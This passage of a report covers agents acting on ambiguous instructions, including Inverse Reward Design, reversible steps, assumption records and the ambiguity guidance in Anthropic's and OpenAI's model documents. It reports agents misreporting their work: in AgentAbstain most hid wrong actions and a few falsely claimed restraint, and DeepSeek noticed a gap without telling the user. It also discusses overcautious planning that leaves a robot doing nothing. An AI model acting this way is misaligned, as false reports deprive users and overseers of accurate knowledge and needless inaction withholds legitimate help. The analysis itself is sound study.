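*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) combines worst-case planning with inference about a designer's intentions. It treats her reward function as evidence of those intentions, because she wrote it with particular situations in mind.

Someone might write a rule that deletes every backup more than 90 days old, at a time when the system makes a new backup every night. If the nightly job then breaks and nobody notices, every backup will eventually be more than 90 days old, and the rule will delete them all. While the nightly job works, the rule has the same effect whether or not its author wants to keep at least one copy, so the rule isn't evidence that the author would accept losing the last one.

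To formalise this, let w be the weights that the designer really places on features of the world, w′ the weights she wrote down, and M the environment she had in mind. Let φ(w′, M) be the features that a robot would produce on average if it followed w′ in M. The probability that she writes w′ is

P(w′ | w, M) ∝ exp(β × [w · φ(w′, M)])

The expression in square brackets is the value of the robot's behaviour by her real weights. β sets how reliably she chooses a reward function that produces good behaviour, much as α does for a speaker's words. Bayes' rule then gives

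P(w | w′, M) ∝ P(w′ | w, M) × P(w)

Normalising the first formula requires summing over every reward function she could have written. These reward functions correspond to the alternative utterances in an RSA model.

In the main example, the designer has in mind a map with grass, dirt paths and a target, and the robot later meets lava. Since the first map had no lava, her stated weights would have led to the same behaviour there whatever she thinks of lava. The robot's beliefs about the lava weight therefore stay as they were before it saw her weights. It draws several possible sets of weights from the posterior and picks the route whose worst result across those sets is best.

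Some invented numbers show why it needs both steps. The target is worth 15 and each step costs 1. The short route takes 4 steps and crosses one square of lava, while the long one takes 10 steps and avoids it. The robot considers three equally likely values for a square of lava:

| Plan | Lava is −20 | Lava is 0 | Lava is +20 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | −9 | 11 | 31 | 11 | −9 |
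| Long route | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Stay where it is | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulated maps, robots that inferred the intended reward and planned cautiously entered lava much less often than robots that took the stated reward literally. A robot that accounts for its uncertainty about the intended reward still enters the lava if it maximises the average reward across the possibilities, and goes around only if it plans for the worst case.

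This caution can leave the robot doing nothing. Suppose the long route crosses one square of ice, which the designer didn't think of either and which has the same range of possible values. The route's worst case falls to −15, so the robot stays where it is. Real buildings are full of things that no designer has given a weight, so a robot with a broad prior would avoid nearly every route. The table is also based on the assumption that staying put is harmless. If the designer sent the robot to close a leaking valve, standing still could be the worst choice, and the robot would need some way to know that.

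Giving a robot a better prior helps more than making its planner less cautious. If the prior already reflects that people dislike damage to robots and floors, the robot can assign lava a low value and ice a mildly negative one, so it has little reason to stop at the first unfamiliar surface.

### Taking a reversible step first

The holding folder did well in the first table because it cost 2 under both readings. That assumed somebody would sort out a mistake in time. Now suppose the folder empties itself after 30 days. If the user meant the server's backups, she must notice before then that the wrong files are in it. Let q be the probability that she does. The expected cost of moving the files is then

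2 + 0.2 × (1 − q) × 100 = 2 + 20 × (1 − q)

This is 4 at q = 0.9 and 12 at q = 0.5, which is already worse than doing nothing. At q = 0 it is 22, and deleting the files immediately would have been slightly better, because the folder only postponed the same loss.

A reversible step can also fail to do what the user wants. If she asked for the deletion because the backups contain customers' personal data, moving them to a folder that keeps them for another month doesn't carry out her instruction. Some actions have no reversible version, though an assistant can often draft a message instead of sending it, or choose a booking with free cancellation.

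OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, recommends changes the assistant can easily reverse over changes the user would have to reverse. It also recommends backing up the present state before an irreversible step, trying a dry run where possible, and documenting what the assistant did and how to undo it. The documentation matters most when the user is away.

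### Recording the assumption

An agent can store its assumption next to the formula. For the backups, the record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reading used | Backups more than a year old |
| Reading set aside | Backups from the retired server, 0.2 |
| Evidence | In May she used "old" for files from the previous year |
| Action | Moved 14 files to the holding folder |
| How to undo it | Move them back before 6 November |

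The record includes the rejected reading, which the formula omits, but it prevents a loss only if it is accurate and someone acts on it before the folder empties. If the deletion were irreversible, she could use the record only to learn why her files are gone.

Agents may not faithfully report that they acted on an uncertain reading. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), agents that wrongly went ahead usually presented the result as if nothing were wrong, and a few claimed to have held back.

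A model can also notice a gap without reporting it. In the "xxxx" test, DeepSeek usually noted in its analysis that the shopper's requirements were unknown, but acted anyway. A user who sees only the purchase can't tell that DeepSeek noticed the gap. OpenAI shows users at most a summary of the reasoning that some of its models write before answering, so users may never see an assumption stated only there.

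Having the software save the rejected readings when the translator drops them is probably safer than having a model reconstruct its assumptions at the end. This works only for translators that list their readings first, because the software can't save a reading the model never considered, such as the retired server.

There is less evidence on whether users read such records. Neither of these experiments included users who could have read one. OpenAI warns that a user who has to confirm many trivial actions may get into the habit of confirming everything. This is a design argument with no measurements to support it, but users could easily get into a similar habit of accepting a report that lists forty assumptions without reading it.

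A short report should therefore start with the assumptions that have the highest expected loss, rather than the ones the agent was least sure of. The expected loss from deleting the backups at once was 20. A guess between two equally likely file names might have an expected loss of 0.5, even though the agent was less certain about it.

Software can also use some of the record without a person reading it. OpenAI wants an agent and its user to agree on a scope of autonomy before a long task, and wants the agreement stored in a partly structured form. Its example has fields for permitted tools, the latest time, the maximum cost and constraints on tools, plus a free-text field. The platform can enforce a spending limit automatically. An assumption about what "old" means would probably end up in the free text, where software can't easily check it.

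### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published guidance on how literally their models should take an instruction. Anthropic's is in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026), and OpenAI's is in its Model Spec. This report uses the October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, which OpenAI has since updated twice, most recently in August 2026. The changes listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mainly concern teenagers, false premises and the limits of the models' abilities, so the guidance on ambiguity has probably stayed much the same, although both updates also included small unlisted edits.

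Anthropic wants Claude to interpret a request "neither too literally nor too liberally", and gives an example of each mistake. Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several words, so giving only one could be too literal. Someone who wants a smoother essay probably doesn't want new content, so changing the substance would be too liberal. Claude should also respect preferences users might not think to mention, such as staying in the same programming language.

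OpenAI similarly tells its models to consider the intent and context behind the words, including the user's history. It also sets a stricter-sounding limit by barring the assistant from pursuing goals that the instructions don't directly state or logically dictate. For example, the assistant may advise a user about a conflict with a colleague but may not message the colleague on its own initiative.

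An OpenAI model can therefore use implicit preferences to interpret a task, but not to take on a new one. The line between the two isn't always clear. Patrolling the kitchen and the bedroom for a fortnight arguably counts as interpretation, because "check" could mean that. Washing the cups the robot finds in the kitchen would be a new task, however much the owner would like it. Anthropic similarly says that if Claude notices other bugs while fixing one, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them.

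The larger difference is what each company emphasises when the meaning remains unclear. Anthropic tells Claude to look for the most plausible interpretation, to avoid assuming too much about what the user "really" wants, and to ask if the ambiguity is genuine. This guidance includes no probability threshold for genuine ambiguity, so it is unclear whether Claude should ask when one reading has a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.2.

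OpenAI gives more weight to consequences. It tells its models to give "a robust answer or a safe guess" if they can, state their assumptions, and ask questions as appropriate. When they act in the world, they should minimise the expected irreversible costs of a misunderstanding. If uncertainty persists, their assumptions should be acceptable across the plausible scenarios. This guidance combines several of the decision rules. A robust answer works under every reading, and minimising irreversible costs is a version of the expected-cost rule.

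OpenAI's guidance fairly directly supports moving the backups to the holding folder. In its closest example, a user wants to get rid of old promotional emails, and the assistant suggests archiving them instead of deleting them. But the assistant asks for approval first, which the agent with the backups can't do. If the user meant the server's backups, she never authorised the agent even to move the year-old ones.

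Anthropic advises Claude to start with the most likely reading of an instruction, but a reading being the most likely isn't enough to justify deleting files. Anthropic also warns Claude against actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even when someone has asked for them.

One of Anthropic's examples comes close to a plan that satisfies every reading. A business has told Claude to respond "only in formal English", and a user writes in French. The business may have cared only about formality and forgotten about other languages, or it may want English every time. If nothing else settles the matter, Anthropic suggests that Claude might answer formally in both languages. This breaks the second reading because the answer includes French, so a system that only tested formulas would miss the option. But it still gives the business and the user most of what they probably want.

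Both companies also discourage excessive caution. Anthropic considers unhelpfulness a real downside and lists asking more questions than a simple task needs as a fault. OpenAI tells its models to assume that users have the preferences of an average, reasonable person, and so to avoid trivial questions. In the framework of *Inverse Reward Design*, this assumption would be a narrower prior, which gives a cautious planner fewer reasons to do nothing.

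These documents describe intended behaviour, and neither company claims that its models always follow them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that training can lag behind the Spec, accidentally teach conflicting behaviour, or generalise in unexpected ways. OpenAI has also released 596 test prompts covering 225 parts of the Spec. With fewer than three prompts per part on average, each a short conversation, even a perfect score would be weak evidence of how a model fills dozens of gaps during a long task while its user is away.
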